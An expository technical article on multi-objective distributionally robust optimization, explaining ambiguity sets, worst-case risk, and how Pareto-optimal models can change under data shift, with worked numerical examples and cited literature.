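# Distributionally robust optimization with several objectives: worst-case distributions and Pareto optimality

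## What do distributional robustness and Pareto optimality mean?

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) is a branch of mathematical optimization that seeks decisions that perform well even when the probability distribution of the data is uncertain. In machine learning, the decision is a model, and the concern is that the data it is used on will follow a different distribution from its training data. Multi-objective optimization deals with decisions judged by several criteria, where improving one often worsens another. A choice is Pareto-optimal, a term named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, if no available alternative is better on one criterion without being worse on another. Each field has settled definitions, but when a model has several objectives and an uncertain distribution, "the worst case" no longer has an obvious meaning.

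### One loss, many distributions

A model with parameters θ incurs a loss ℓ(θ; ξ) on a data point ξ. Ordinary training fixes a nominal distribution P and minimizes the expected loss $\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim P}[\ell(\theta;\xi)]$. In practice P is usually the empirical distribution, which puts weight 1/N on each of N training examples.

Nobody knows the true distribution exactly, though, and a model tuned to P can end up tuned to the errors in P. Statisticians know this as overfitting, decision analysts as the optimizer's curse. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, describe one remedy, robust optimization, which drops probabilities altogether and guards against the worst single data value in some set. It treats far-fetched values and everyday ones alike, so it tends to be overcautious. DRO keeps the expectation but takes it under the worst distribution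 in a set:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sup_{Q\in\mathcal{U}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim Q}[\ell(\theta;\xi)].$$

Here $\mathcal{U}$ is the ambiguity set, the set of distributions around P that we want protection against, and "sup" (supremum) means the largest value, or the upper limit that the values approach if none of them reaches it. The inner quantity is the model's worst-case risk. Surveys commonly credit Herbert Scarf with the first problem of this kind. In 1958, he asked how much stock a newsvendor should order if only the mean and variance of demand are known.

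The choice of $\mathcal{U}$ affects how cautious the answer is. Rahimian and Mehrotra (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, point out the two extremes. If $\mathcal{U}$ contains only the true distribution, the problem is ordinary expected-loss minimization. If it contains every distribution on the possible data, the problem is robust optimization again, since the worst distribution can put all its weight on the worst data value.

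### What an ambiguity set allows

The usual way to get something between those extremes is a ball: all distributions Q whose distance from P is at most some radius ρ. One family of distances, the f-divergences, works through the ratio dQ/dP, which tells how many times more common a data point is under Q than under P:

$$D_f(Q\,|\,P)=\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim P}\!\left[f\!\left(\tfrac{dQ}{dP}(\xi)\right)\right].$$

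The function f is convex with f(1) = 0, so the divergence is zero when the distribution is unchanged. Setting f(t) = (t − 1)² gives the chi-squared divergence, and f(t) = t log t gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

Suppose 90% of the training images show daytime scenes, on which a model has loss 0.1, and 10% show night scenes, on which it has loss 1.0. The expected loss is 0.19. If the share of night scenes moves from 0.1 to q, the chi-squared divergence is (q − 0.1)²/0.09. A ball of radius ρ = 1 therefore allows q to reach 0.4, and the worst-case risk is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.46. This equals the nominal mean, 0.19, plus √ρ times the standard deviation of the loss, 0.27. The same formula holds for any chi-squared ball small enough that no data point would need a negative weight, so minimizing the worst-case risk over such a ball resembles penalizing the variance of the loss.

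The other common form has no radius and charges for distance instead:

$$\sup_{Q}\ \Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim Q}[\ell(\theta;\xi)]-\lambda D_f(Q\,|\,P)\Big\}.$$

A large λ makes shifts expensive and keeps Q near P. Duality links the two forms, and *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025), on training language models from preferences, includes the standard result. In terms of the penalty it amounts to this: the worst-case risk over a ball of radius ρ equals the smallest value, over all λ ≥ 0, of the penalized supremum plus λρ. In the example the right λ is 0.135. The penalized problem then picks the same distribution, q = 0.4, with value 0.46 − 0.135 = 0.325, and adding back λρ = 0.135 recovers 0.46. (The same duality makes DRO trainable, since it replaces the search over distributions with a search over one or two extra numbers.)

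The two forms are closely related, but they can treat models differently when λ and ρ are fixed in advance, because the λ that matches a given ρ depends on the model. At a fixed λ, the shift is larger for a model whose night loss far exceeds its day loss than for a model whose losses are nearly even, whereas a ball allows the same maximum shift for every model. The penalized value is also lower than the expected loss under the distribution it selects, so 0.325 is not the loss to expect at night-heavy test time.

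A KL ball of radius about 0.31 would also be just large enough to include q = 0.4. KL and chi-squared differ little when there are only two kinds of image. When there are many, each data point's weight in the worst-case distribution grows exponentially with its loss under a KL penalty, but linearly, with a floor at zero, under a chi-squared penalty. The KL penalty therefore puts more weight on the few examples with the highest loss.

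More important for a user, KL and chi-squared sets can only reweight data that can already occur under P. If P contains no night scenes, both divergences are infinite for any Q that contains some, so the worst-case risk does not account for night scenes. Yang, Zhou and Lu (2025), in *Nested Stochastic Gradient Descent for Sinkhorn Distance-Regularized Distributionally Robust Optimization*, argue that if a face detector's nominal data cover only faces from a majority group, no f-divergence penalty will make it robust for the groups left out. This does not hold for every f-divergence, because, as Kuhn and colleagues explain, total variation and a few others remain finite when Q contains entirely new data, though much of the literature then explicitly excludes such distributions.

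Wasserstein sets allow data to move. Picture P and Q as two piles of sand, together with a cost for carrying a grain from one place to another. The Wasserstein distance is the cheapest total cost of reshaping the first pile into the second, and the radius is a transport budget. In *Private and Distributionally Robust Federated Multiclass Classification* (2026) a data point consists of features x and a label y, and the cost of turning (x, y) into (x′, y′) is

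$$\|x-x'\|+\kappa\,\mathbf{1}\{y\neq y'\},$$

so a grain pays for the distance its features travel, plus a flat fee κ if its label changes. With κ = 1 and a budget of 0.05, a shift could flip the labels of 5% of the data, or move every image by 0.05, or move a tenth of the images by 0.5. All of these can produce images that never appeared in training.

However, Wasserstein distances are computationally hard to handle for high-dimensional data. For the simplest version of the distance, which weights the probability mass moved by how far it moves, the worst-case risk is at most the nominal expected loss plus the radius times the loss function's Lipschitz constant (the fastest rate at which the loss can change as a data point moves). Kuhn and colleagues report that this bound is exact for logistic regression and many other linear prediction models.

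### Why a single objective is tidy

With one objective, DRO gives each model a single number, its worst-case risk, whatever the ambiguity set. In the example of day and night images with a chi-squared ball of radius 1, the model above has a worst-case risk of 0.46. A second model, with loss 0.3 by day and 0.4 by night, has a higher nominal loss, 0.31, but a worst-case risk of only 0.34. A third, with loss 0.4 by day and 0.3 by night, does worst when the night scenes disappear, and its worst-case risk is 0.40. The third model has a different worst-case distribution from the other two, but all three can still be ranked by worst-case risk, with the second model best and the first worst.

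A second convenience of having a single loss is that adding mixtures of scenarios to the ambiguity set does not change the worst-case expected loss. Suppose the set contains only fog, snow and darkness, but real conditions will be a mixture of them. The expected loss under any mixture is a weighted average of the expected losses under the three scenarios, so it cannot exceed the largest of them.

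### Several objectives, no uncertainty

Now suppose one network has two tasks, segmenting a street image and estimating depth, with a shared encoder feeding two output heads. Yang, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *From Dual Tracking to Clipping*, write the general problem with m objectives as the minimization of a vector,

$$\min_\theta\ \big[\phi^1(\theta),\dots,\phi^m(\theta)\big],\qquad \phi^i(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim P^i}[\ell^i(\theta;\xi)],$$

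where each objective i has its own loss and its own nominal distribution $P^i$. Usually no θ minimizes all the entries together. Imagine that only five trained networks are available:

| Model | Segmentation loss | Depth loss | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.50 | Pareto-optimal |
| B | 0.35 | 0.35 | Pareto-optimal |
| C | 0.50 | 0.10 | Pareto-optimal |
| D | 0.35 | 0.50 | weakly Pareto-optimal only |
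| E | 0.60 | 0.60 | neither |

One model dominates another if it is no worse on every objective and better on at least one. It strictly dominates if it is better on every objective. A model is Pareto-optimal when no available model dominates it, and weakly Pareto-optimal when none strictly dominates it. (Much of the literature uses the terms "efficient" and "weakly efficient".) Model B dominates D because it matches D on segmentation and beats it on depth, so D is not Pareto-optimal. D is still weakly Pareto-optimal, because no model in the table beats it on both tasks. Model A beats E on both tasks, so E is neither. The Pareto set is {A, B, C}, and the Pareto front is the set of their three loss vectors.

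Dominance leaves A, B and C unranked because choosing among them requires a judgment about how much segmentation accuracy to give up for better depth accuracy. Scalarization encodes that judgment in a single number that an ordinary optimizer can minimize. The simplest version is the weighted sum $\sum_i w_i\phi^i(\theta)$, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. If all the weights are positive, any minimizer is Pareto-optimal, since a dominating model would have a smaller sum. If some weights are zero, a minimizer is only guaranteed to be weakly Pareto-optimal. With no weight on depth, for instance, every model that ties for the best segmentation loss is a minimizer, however bad its depth estimates.

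When a problem is not convex, some Pareto-optimal models may not minimize any weighted sum of the losses. B is an example in the table. With weight w on segmentation, A's weighted loss is 0.5 − 0.4w and C's is 0.1 + 0.4w, so the lower of the two is never above 0.30, while B's is always 0.35. The point halfway between A and C, (0.30, 0.30), would beat B on both objectives, but no available model achieves it. If the admissible parameters formed a convex set and every objective were a convex function, averaging the parameters of A and C would give a model at least as good as the average of their losses. De Weer, Sigmund and Eichfelder (2026), in *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization*, state the classical theorem that if the achievable loss vectors, together with all vectors worse than them, form a convex set, then every weakly Pareto-optimal solution minimizes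 some weighted sum.

Training deep networks is a nonconvex problem, so the exception matters in practice. When the front is concave, minimizing a weighted sum of the objectives finds only the endpoints (A and C in the table), as Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) note in their survey, *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning*. In engineering, De Weer and colleagues computed fronts for the design of load-bearing structures and found some that were nonconvex and even split into separate pieces.

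Chebyshev scalarization avoids the gap by minimizing the largest weighted loss,

$$\min_\theta\ \max_i\ \alpha_i\big(\phi^i(\theta)-z_i\big),$$

where the $z_i$ are reference values at or slightly below the best achievable loss on each objective. Take z = (0, 0) and equal weights: B scores 0.175, A and C score 0.25, and B wins. The general argument is short if the reference values are strictly below what any model achieves. Given a weakly Pareto-optimal model, choose each weight in inverse proportion to that model's gap $\phi^i-z_i$, so that all its weighted gaps are equal. A model with a smaller maximum would have to be better on every objective, and by assumption no such model exists. *Integral Global Optimality Conditions and an Algorithm for Multiobjective Problems* (2022) likewise notes that this result, unlike the one for weighted sums, needs no convexity.

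The method can return a model that is only weakly Pareto-optimal. With weights 10/17 and 7/17, for example, D ties with A and B for the best score. A unique minimizer is always Pareto-optimal. Another drawback is that the maximum has kinks where the objective that attains it changes, which slows gradient-based training, according to Chen and colleagues.

Bokrantz and Fredriksson (2017), in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for Pareto efficiency in robust multiobjective optimization*, state the general rule behind both methods. If a scalarizing function increases whenever one loss rises and none falls, its minimizers are Pareto-optimal. Conversely, every Pareto-optimal solution minimizes some convex function that increases whenever all the losses rise, and for convex problems a linear function is enough. These results assume that each model has one known loss vector, and some fail when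 the losses are uncertain.

### A supremum over vectors

Putting the two ideas together looks easy on paper. Yang and colleagues put the supremum in front of the whole vector of objectives, which without the penalty terms reads

$$\min_\theta\ \sup_{Q^1,\dots,Q^m}\ \big[\mathbb{E}_{Q^1}[\ell^1(\theta;\xi)],\dots,\mathbb{E}_{Q^m}[\ell^m(\theta;\xi)]\big].$$

A supremum needs explanation when the losses are vectors rather than numbers. Suppose fog gives the street-scene network losses of (0.30, 0.70) on segmentation and depth, and darkness gives it (0.60, 0.40). Fog is worse for depth and darkness is worse for segmentation, so neither vector dominates the other. As Bokrantz and Fredriksson observe, the inner maximization is then itself a multi-objective problem for every candidate model. Fixing the priorities among the objectives first would give "the worst case" a definite meaning, but the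 problem would no longer be multi-objective.

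## Why can a Pareto-optimal model stop being Pareto-optimal when the data shift?

As Yang and colleagues point out, a model that is Pareto-optimal under the nominal distributions can lose that status once each objective has its own shifted distribution. In some problems, shifts in the data don't change the Pareto set. A developer can then find the Pareto-optimal models under the nominal distributions and choose among them as usual, accepting that their losses will be higher in use. The difficulty of defining a worst case for a vector matters less in these problems.

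### Two models that change places

Suppose two sources, s1 and s2, each supply half the data, and two models, A and B, each perform two tasks. These models are unrelated to the networks in the earlier table. Each pair below gives the loss on task 1 and then on task 2.

| Data | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| s1 only | (1, 5) | (4, 4) |
| s2 only | (5, 1) | (4, 4) |
| Nominal: half s1, half s2 | (3, 3) | (4, 4) |
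| Task 1 on s2, task 2 on s1 | (5, 5) | (4, 4) |

A dominates B under the nominal mixture. If task 1's data instead come entirely from s2 and task 2's entirely from s1, A's loss is 5 on both tasks and B dominates A.

The reversal needs separate shifts, which are plausible when each task has its own stream of data. Yang and colleagues have in mind networks with a shared encoder, where one task may meet an unfamiliar domain while another suffers from class imbalance. (Under a common shift A's two losses always add up to 6, so B can never dominate it.)

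A smaller shift can leave A Pareto-optimal. Let q₁ be the share of s2 in task 1's data and q₂ the share of s1 in task 2's. A's losses are then 1 + 4q₁ and 1 + 4q₂, so A does worse than B on a task when that task's share exceeds 3/4. If one share is above 3/4 and the other is below, neither model dominates the other, so A remains Pareto-optimal and B becomes Pareto-optimal too. A stops being Pareto-optimal only when both shares are at least 3/4 and at least one exceeds it.

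### Two quadratics

Yang and colleagues illustrate their point with a different toy problem, in which the model is a single number θ. Each of the two objectives has a target xᵢ and an offset bᵢ, and its loss is the squared distance from θ to the target plus the offset:

$$f_i(\theta)=(\theta-x_i)^2+b_i\quad\text{for } i=1,2.$$

One example starts with targets x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 2 and no offsets, adds Gaussian noise to both the targets and the offsets, and keeps the sampled points that no other sampled point dominates. The Pareto front changes shape considerably, and some values of θ that were Pareto-optimal no longer are.

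The Pareto set is the interval between the two targets. Inside it, moving towards one target means moving away from the other. From any point outside it, moving to the nearer end reduces both losses. The nominal targets are 0 and 2, so the nominal Pareto set is [0, 2].

If the second target moves to 1, the Pareto set shrinks to [0, 1]. Compare θ = 1.5 with θ = 1:

| | θ = 1.5 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
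| Targets 0 and 2 | (2.25, 0.25) | (1, 1) |
| Targets 0 and 1 | (2.25, 0.25) | (1, 0) |

Before the target moves, neither model dominates the other. Afterwards, θ = 1 dominates θ = 1.5 because θ = 1 has improved. The losses of θ = 1.5 are unchanged, since the target has gone from half a unit above it to half a unit below, so someone who monitored only the deployed model's losses would not notice that it is now dominated.

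Other shifts leave every nominal optimum Pareto-optimal. If the second target moves to 3, the Pareto set grows to [0, 3], which still contains all the nominal optima. Changing the offsets moves the Pareto front but doesn't change the Pareto set.

Noise in the targets is also harmless once averaged. If x₁ becomes x₁ + ε, where ε has mean zero and variance σ², the expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\theta-x_1-\varepsilon)^2\big]=(\theta-x_1)^2+\sigma^2,$$

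so every θ pays the same extra σ² and the comparisons come out as before. If the Gaussian noise in Yang and colleagues' illustration has mean zero, the damage comes from particular draws, and averaging over enough of them would restore the nominal Pareto set.

Protecting against the worst case does not change the Pareto set here either. If each target can move by up to r in either direction, the worst move is directly away from θ, which turns the loss (θ − x₁)² into (|θ − x₁| + r)². (The formula is the same if the target is random and its mean squared displacement is at most r².) The θ closer to a target still has the lower loss for that target, so the Pareto set remains [0, 2]. With r = 1, the second target may move to 1, which is enough to make θ = 1.5 no longer Pareto-optimal. Yet the worst-case losses are (6.25, 2.25) for θ = 1.5 and (4, 4) for θ = 1, so neither dominates the other.

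The Pareto front moves when worst-case risks replace nominal ones, because worst-case risks cannot be lower if the ambiguity set contains the nominal distribution. *Robust multiobjective optimization & applications in portfolio optimization* (Fliege and Werner, 2014) characterizes where the robust front lies relative to the original one for convex problems. But the front can move far without changing which models are Pareto-optimal.

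### When the Pareto set survives

Dominance compares models one objective at a time, so it depends only on how the models rank on each objective. If the worst-case risk on each objective is a strictly increasing function of the nominal risk, and that function is the same for all models, then the rankings and the Pareto set stay the same. The function may differ between objectives. Two examples are adding σ² to the risk and replacing squared distance with (distance + r)².

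A less obvious case is classification judged by its error rate. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, consider the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer, with an f-divergence ball as the ambiguity set. The worst distribution puts extra weight on the mistakes, and since all mistakes cost the same, it has no reason to favour one over another. The worst-case error rate therefore depends only on the nominal error rate p. For a chi-squared ball of radius δ it is

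$$p+\sqrt{\delta\,p(1-p)},$$

up to a ceiling of 1. With δ = 0.25, a nominal error rate of 10% becomes 25%, and 20% becomes 40%. Hu and colleagues prove, for f-divergence balls, that the order of any two classifiers is the same before and after, as long as the worst-case rates are below 1.

Their theorem concerns one objective, but it applies separately to each of several objectives. If every task has its own f-divergence ball and its own error rate, the nominal and worst-case Pareto sets are the same unless some model's worst-case error rate on a task reaches the maximum. Models with different nominal error rates on that task can then have the same worst-case error rate, so a model can lose the advantage that kept it in the Pareto set.

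This is bad news for anyone hoping to gain robustness, as Hu and colleagues point out, because the procedure is meant to guard against shift but ends up preferring the classifier that fits the training distribution. They blame the ambiguity set for being too flexible, since it lets the weight of each data point change independently of the others.

### Models that differ in sensitivity

Hu and colleagues address this by restricting the shift. The user sorts the data into groups, for example by class or place of collection, and only the groups' shares may change, while the distribution within each group stays fixed. If the chi-squared ball is not too large, the worst-case risk is still the nominal risk plus √δ times a standard deviation, now taken across the groups' risks and weighted by their nominal shares. Hu and colleagues call this standard deviation the sensitivity.

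The example of models A and B has this form, with the two sources as groups. On either task, A's risk is 1 on one source and 5 on the other, so its sensitivity is 2 and its worst-case risk is 3 + 2√δ. B has the same loss everywhere, so its sensitivity is zero and its worst-case risk is always 4. B has a lower worst-case risk than A on both tasks when δ exceeds 1/4, the radius at which a source's share can reach 3/4. At δ = 1, one source can supply all of a task's data, and A's worst-case risk reaches 5.

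A shift in the data changes the Pareto set only if it hurts some models more than others, by enough to outweigh the nominal gap between them. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2020), in *Worst-case sensitivity*, give a version of this result for many ambiguity sets. They split the worst-case cost of a decision into its nominal cost and an extra cost that grows with the size of the set. When the set is small, the extra cost is roughly the decision's sensitivity, a measure of how spread out its costs are, multiplied by a factor that grows with the set. A decision that is best with no ambiguity can therefore lose to a less sensitive one as the set grows. In an inventory problem, they find that sensitivity under one kind of Wasserstein distance is the same for every decision. They consider this a drawback of the distance because it gives no reason to prefer one decision to another. If every objective behaved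 like this, small Wasserstein balls would not, to a first approximation, reorder the decisions.

Which model counts as sensitive also depends on the ambiguity set. Suppose one model has a loss of 0 on 99% of the data and 100 on the rest, while another has a loss of 0 on half the data and 3 on the other half. Their nominal risks are 1 and 1.5. Their standard deviations are about 9.95 and 1.5, so under a chi-squared ball the second model has the lower worst-case risk once the radius exceeds about 0.0035. If the set instead caps the ratio dQ/dP at 1 + ε, the probability of the large loss can rise only from 1% to (1 + ε)%, and the first model has the lower worst-case risk for every ε below 2. Gotoh and colleagues warn that sets with such a cap can favour decisions with a long tail of large losses.

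Such reversals occur with trained classifiers. Hu and colleagues compared ordinary training with their restricted form of DRO on several data sets, using linear models and letting the class shares shift. On the census data set "adult", ordinary training had the lower nominal error rate, 15.3% against 18.7%, but the higher worst-case rate, 30.4% against 19.1%. On "satimage", the robust method had a higher nominal error rate, 32.2% against 25.2%, and did no better in the worst case, where the rates were 39.6% and 39.5%. Each comparison involves a single objective. For one model to dominate another after a shift, it must become at least as good on every objective where it was worse. This took two reversals for A and B, but only one for θ = 1 and θ = 1.5, because θ = 1 already had the lower first loss.

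For some pairs of objectives, a given kind of shift can change only one of them. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) considers a hospital model that satisfies equalized odds, meaning that among patients with the same true outcome, error rates are equal across demographic groups. If only the frequency of the outcome within each group changes, a fixed model still satisfies equalized odds, though other fairness criteria can drift. Suppose two models both satisfy equalized odds. The first misses 20% of sick patients and wrongly flags 5% of healthy ones, while the second misses 5% and wrongly flags 12%. When 10% of patients in every group are sick, their total error rates are 6.5% and 11.3%, so the first model dominates because it is equally fair and more accurate. When half are sick, the error rates are 12.5% and 8.5%, and the second model dominates.

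How often the order changes in practice is less clear. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), which describes a software library for testing models when data sources shift, cites a common finding, known as "accuracy on the line", that models with higher accuracy on familiar data also tend to have higher accuracy on shifted data, in a nearly linear relation. If every objective followed a rising line exactly, the Pareto set would stay the same. But the relation fails on some benchmarks. Across five training runs in the library's own tests, worst-group accuracy (accuracy on the group a model handles worst) on familiar data did not strongly predict worst-group accuracy after the shift.

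*Beyond Random Splits* (2026) reports much larger changes in the ranking of models that predict how strongly drugs bind to proteins. Rank correlation is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. It was 0.895 between the model rankings under two kinds of chemical shift, but below −0.7 between either of those rankings and the ranking under a "dual" shift, which is both chemical and biological. These correlations compare shifts with each other, not with the nominal data, but two rankings that differ this much cannot both match the nominal ranking.

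### One shift, the worst case and the reverse case

The claim that Pareto optimality "fails under shift" can mean several things, one of which is that it fails under a particular shift. *Multi-objective Robust Optimization using a Post-optimality Sensitivity Analysis Technique* (2014), on wind turbine design, measures this by placing a Pareto-optimal design in a new environment and scoring it as one plus the number of alternatives that dominate it there. A score of 1 means the design is still Pareto-optimal. In the last row of the table of A and B, A would score 2.

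The claim that a model stops being Pareto-optimal may instead mean that another model's vector of worst-case risks, one per objective, dominates its own. When the objectives' distributions can shift separately, this is a stronger claim than saying that the model is dominated under some combination of shifts. If B's worst-case vector dominates A's, then B also dominates A when each objective has the distribution that is worst for A, because A then has its worst-case losses and B's losses are at most its own worst-case losses. The converse is false, since moving one target eliminates θ = 1.5 from the Pareto set, but taking the worst case over all permitted moves does not.

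A nominally dominated model can also become Pareto-optimal without displacing any other model. When the second target moves from 2 to 3, θ = 2.5 enters the Pareto set and no model leaves. Such cases have long interested engineers for practical reasons. Deb and Gupta (2006), in *Introducing robustness in multi-objective optimization*, observed that users may not want the globally best solutions if these are very sensitive to perturbations. Daulton, Cakmak and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization Under Input Noise*, give the example of freeze-drying vaccines. A higher shelf temperature makes drying more efficient, but the temperature fluctuates, and the product is ruined above a critical threshold. A cooler setting may therefore be better despite its worse nominal results.

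They also plot a toy problem in which one design beats another on nominal values but can do much worse once noise disturbs the design parameter. The example is only similar to that of A and B, because the noise affects all objectives at once and they compare what each design achieves with at least 90% probability rather than in the worst case. The practical consequence is still the same. A procedure that computes the nominal Pareto set first and then discards its fragile members will never find model B, because B was not in that set.

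## Why is there usually no single worst-case distribution for several objectives?

Model B overtook model A in the earlier example only because the two tasks' data shifted in opposite directions. When both tasks use the same data, B can never dominate A. But B can still have the better vector of worst-case risks, because A's worst losses on the two tasks occur under different distributions, and the vector combines them.

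### Models A and B on shared data

Let q be the share of source s1 in the data that both tasks use. Model A's losses are then

$$(5-4q,\ \ 1+4q).$$

These always add up to 6, whereas B's add up to 8, which is why B cannot dominate A.

Suppose that q can differ from its nominal value of 0.5 by at most r. A's loss on task 1 is highest at q = 0.5 − r, its loss on task 2 is highest at q = 0.5 + r, and both of these highest losses equal 3 + 4r. A's per-objective worst case, the vector made of each objective's own worst-case risk, is therefore (3 + 4r, 3 + 4r). It is worse than B's (4, 4) on both tasks once r exceeds 0.25. With r = 0.3 the comparison looks like this:

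| Data | Model A | Model B | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.2 | (4.2, 1.8) | (4, 4) | neither dominates |
| q = 0.5 | (3, 3) | (4, 4) | A dominates |
| q = 0.8 | (1.8, 4.2) | (4, 4) | neither dominates |
| Per-objective worst case | (4.2, 4.2) | (4, 4) | B dominates |

A dominates B for every q from 0.25 to 0.75. Over the rest of the permitted range, A is worse on one task by at most 0.2 and better on the other by more than 2. Most people would take A, but a developer who compares per-objective worst cases will take B. (B does make sense for someone with a firm limit of 4 on each loss, because A can break that limit on one task or the other.)

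### An upper bound that no distribution attains

With one objective, a model can incur a loss equal to its worst-case risk, or very close to it. For vectors, the natural counterpart of a supremum is the least upper bound, the smallest vector that is at least as large as every member of the set in every component. It exists for every bounded set, but it may be far from any member. For a model's loss vectors, it is the vector of per-objective worst cases. If q can take any value from 0 to 1, A's loss vectors form the line segment from (5, 1) to (1, 5). Their least upper bound is (5, 5), and the nearest vector that A can produce is its nominal one, (3, 3).

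Krüger (2018) notes in *On Minmax Robustness for Multiobjective Optimization with Decision or Parameter Uncertainty* that there is no universal concept of a supremum in two or more dimensions. One substitute in the thesis is the supremal set, the boundary of the region containing the attainable vectors and everything better than them. For A, this set includes the whole segment because no point on the segment is worse than another on both tasks. In this sense every common shift is a worst case for A, so A has no single worst case.

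Sometimes one scenario really is worst for every objective, but this can depend on the decision. Schöbel and Zhou-Kangas (2021), in *The price of multiobjective robustness*, give an example in which the decision is a pair of numbers between −2 and 2 and the objectives are

$$f_1=\xi_1x_1+x_2,\qquad f_2=-x_1-\xi_2x_2.$$

The parameters (ξ₁, ξ₂) can be (−3, 1.5), (−1, 2) or (1, 2.5). For the decision (−1, 1), the first scenario gives the highest value of both objectives. For the decision (2, 2), the three scenarios give (−4, −5), (0, −6) and (4, −7), so the per-objective worst case is (4, −5), which no single scenario produces. In ordinary DRO, the worst distribution can change with the decision, and with several objectives it can also differ between objectives for the same decision.

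For a chi-squared ball, the correlation between the losses determines how far the bound lies from anything attainable. Let μᵢ and σᵢ be the nominal mean and standard deviation of loss i, and let c be the correlation of the two losses across data points. If the radius ρ is small enough for the earlier formula (mean plus √ρ standard deviations) to hold, the distribution that is worst for objective 1 multiplies each point's weight by 1 + √ρ(ℓ¹ − μ₁)/σ₁. The expected losses under that distribution are

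$$\big(\mu_1+\sqrt{\rho}\,\sigma_1,\ \ \mu_2+c\sqrt{\rho}\,\sigma_2\big).$$

The per-objective worst case has the same first entry, but its second entry is μ₂ + √ρσ₂. The two vectors agree only if c = 1 or the second loss never varies. When the losses are uncorrelated, the data that are worst for objective 1 leave objective 2 at its nominal loss. Model A is the extreme case c = −1, in which one loss falls as far as the other rises.

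The attainable loss vectors fill an ellipse, and the per-objective worst case is the upper right corner of the box around it. A single shift can raise both losses at once, but not by their full worst-case increases. If each loss rises by the same fraction of its own worst-case increase, that fraction is at most √((1 + c)/2), where c is the correlation between the losses. This is 71% for uncorrelated losses and 87% for a correlation of 0.5. If a street-scene network has high losses on the same images for both tasks, the bound given by the corner may be nearly attainable. The correlation depends on the model as well as the data, so this bound can be much tighter for one network than for another tested on the same images.

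### Joint and product ambiguity sets

A shift in a two-objective problem is a pair of distributions (Q¹, Q²), one for each objective. When the shifts are separate, any permitted Q¹ can occur with any permitted Q², so the set of pairs is a product, $\mathcal{U}^1\times\mathcal{U}^2$. When only some combinations can occur, the set is joint. A common shift is the strictest joint set, since it allows only pairs of the form (Q, Q).

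Mastrogiacomo, Rocca and Tarsia, in *Multi-objective optimization and its connection to multivariate risk measures*, start from a general set of vectors of distributions, with one distribution for each objective. For each objective, they compute the worst-case risk over the projection of this set, which contains every distribution that the objective faces in at least one permitted vector. The projections do not record which distributions occur together. For example, with two objectives and a set $\mathcal{U}$ of distributions, the set of all pairs (Q, Q) with Q in $\mathcal{U}$ and the product $\mathcal{U}\times\mathcal{U}$ both have the projections $\mathcal{U}$ and $\mathcal{U}$, so they give the same worst-case risk for each objective.

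If the set is a product, there is no such information to lose. Bokrantz and Fredriksson illustrate this with two objectives that each have their own three scenarios. The nine combinations give loss vectors that form a grid in a rectangle, including its upper right corner. Any scalarizing function that never falls when a loss rises takes its largest value at that corner, so the corner can replace the whole set. With more objectives, the rectangle becomes a hyperrectangle. For model A, separate shifts over the full range produce every vector in the square from (1, 1) to (5, 5), while common shifts produce only the diagonal that misses the corner (5, 5).

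Some work on algorithms assumes that uncertainties are independent across objectives. *Multi-objective minmax robust combinatorial optimization with cardinality-constrained uncertainty* (Raith, Schmidt and colleagues, 2017) does this so that its results hold both for per-objective worst cases and for set-based comparison, which looks at all the loss vectors a solution can produce. In its application, choosing routes for hazardous materials, the paper limits how many road segments can exceed their nominal cost, to avoid assuming an accident on every road at once. This makes the worst case for each objective less pessimistic. However, pessimism across objectives remains, because each objective has its own limit and the segments that go wrong for one need not be those that go wrong for another.

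The lost information matters when someone is willing to trade one loss against another. Mastrogiacomo and colleagues allow for this by letting the decision-maker compare solutions on combinations of the objectives. Suppose someone judges a model by two scores, each equal to one loss plus half of the other. If q can take any value from 0 to 1, A's scores are 5.5 − 2q and 3.5 + 2q, so neither can exceed 5.5. B scores 6 on both, so A is better on both scores under every common shift. Calculating the scores from the projections adds worst-case risks that come from different distributions. This gives A 5 + 2.5 = 7.5 on both scores, which makes B look better. Mastrogiacomo and colleagues show that the two calculations agree when the ambiguity set is a product or when each score depends on only one loss.

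For joint sets, Bokrantz and Fredriksson object that the per-objective worst case sacrifices quality under possible errors to protect against impossible combinations of them. *Robust Optimization of Uncertain Multiobjective Problems via Epigraphical Reformulations* (2022) also warns that it overlooks the parameters the objectives share and may give solutions too conservative for practical use. The per-objective worst case is convenient because it turns the problem into an ordinary multi-objective one, with one known vector for each solution, as Chlumsky-Harttmann, Schmidt and Schöbel point out in *Approaches for Biobjective Integer Linear Robust Optimization* (2023). It also gives a valid guarantee for each objective taken alone. A developer who does not know how the shifts are related can rely on it, at the risk of choosing a model like B.

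### Which kind of set a real problem has

The ambiguity set is closest to a product of separate sets, one per task, when each task has its own dataset. If a shared encoder serves a speech task trained on phone calls and a vision task trained on street images, a new accent among the callers has nothing to do with fog in the images. A product set is still partly a modelling choice, because launching the system in a new country could change both the calls and the images at once.

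When each input has several labels, as in many multi-task benchmarks, the ambiguity set is usually joint. For example, if the same image is used to compute both the segmentation loss and the depth loss, any reweighting of the images affects both losses at once. The labels can still become inaccurate separately, as when a depth sensor drifts but the segmentation labels stay accurate.

A shared budget can also make a set joint when the shifts have separate causes. In the Wasserstein set from earlier, changing a label has a transport cost of 1 and the budget is 0.05. If each image has two labels and each change counts separately toward the budget, a shift can change 5% of the first task's labels, 5% of the second's, or 2.5% of each. It cannot change 5% of both, which is what the per-objective worst case assumes.

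Some tasks share only part of their data. Suppose a fraction s of each task's data comes from a common pool and the rest from its own pool, and each pool can contain any mixture of the two sources. Model A's losses then add up to at most 10 − 4s, and its worst vector with equal losses is (5 − 2s, 5 − 2s). B can dominate A under some shift only if the tasks share less than half of their data. The per-objective worst case is (5, 5) for every s, even when they share all of it.

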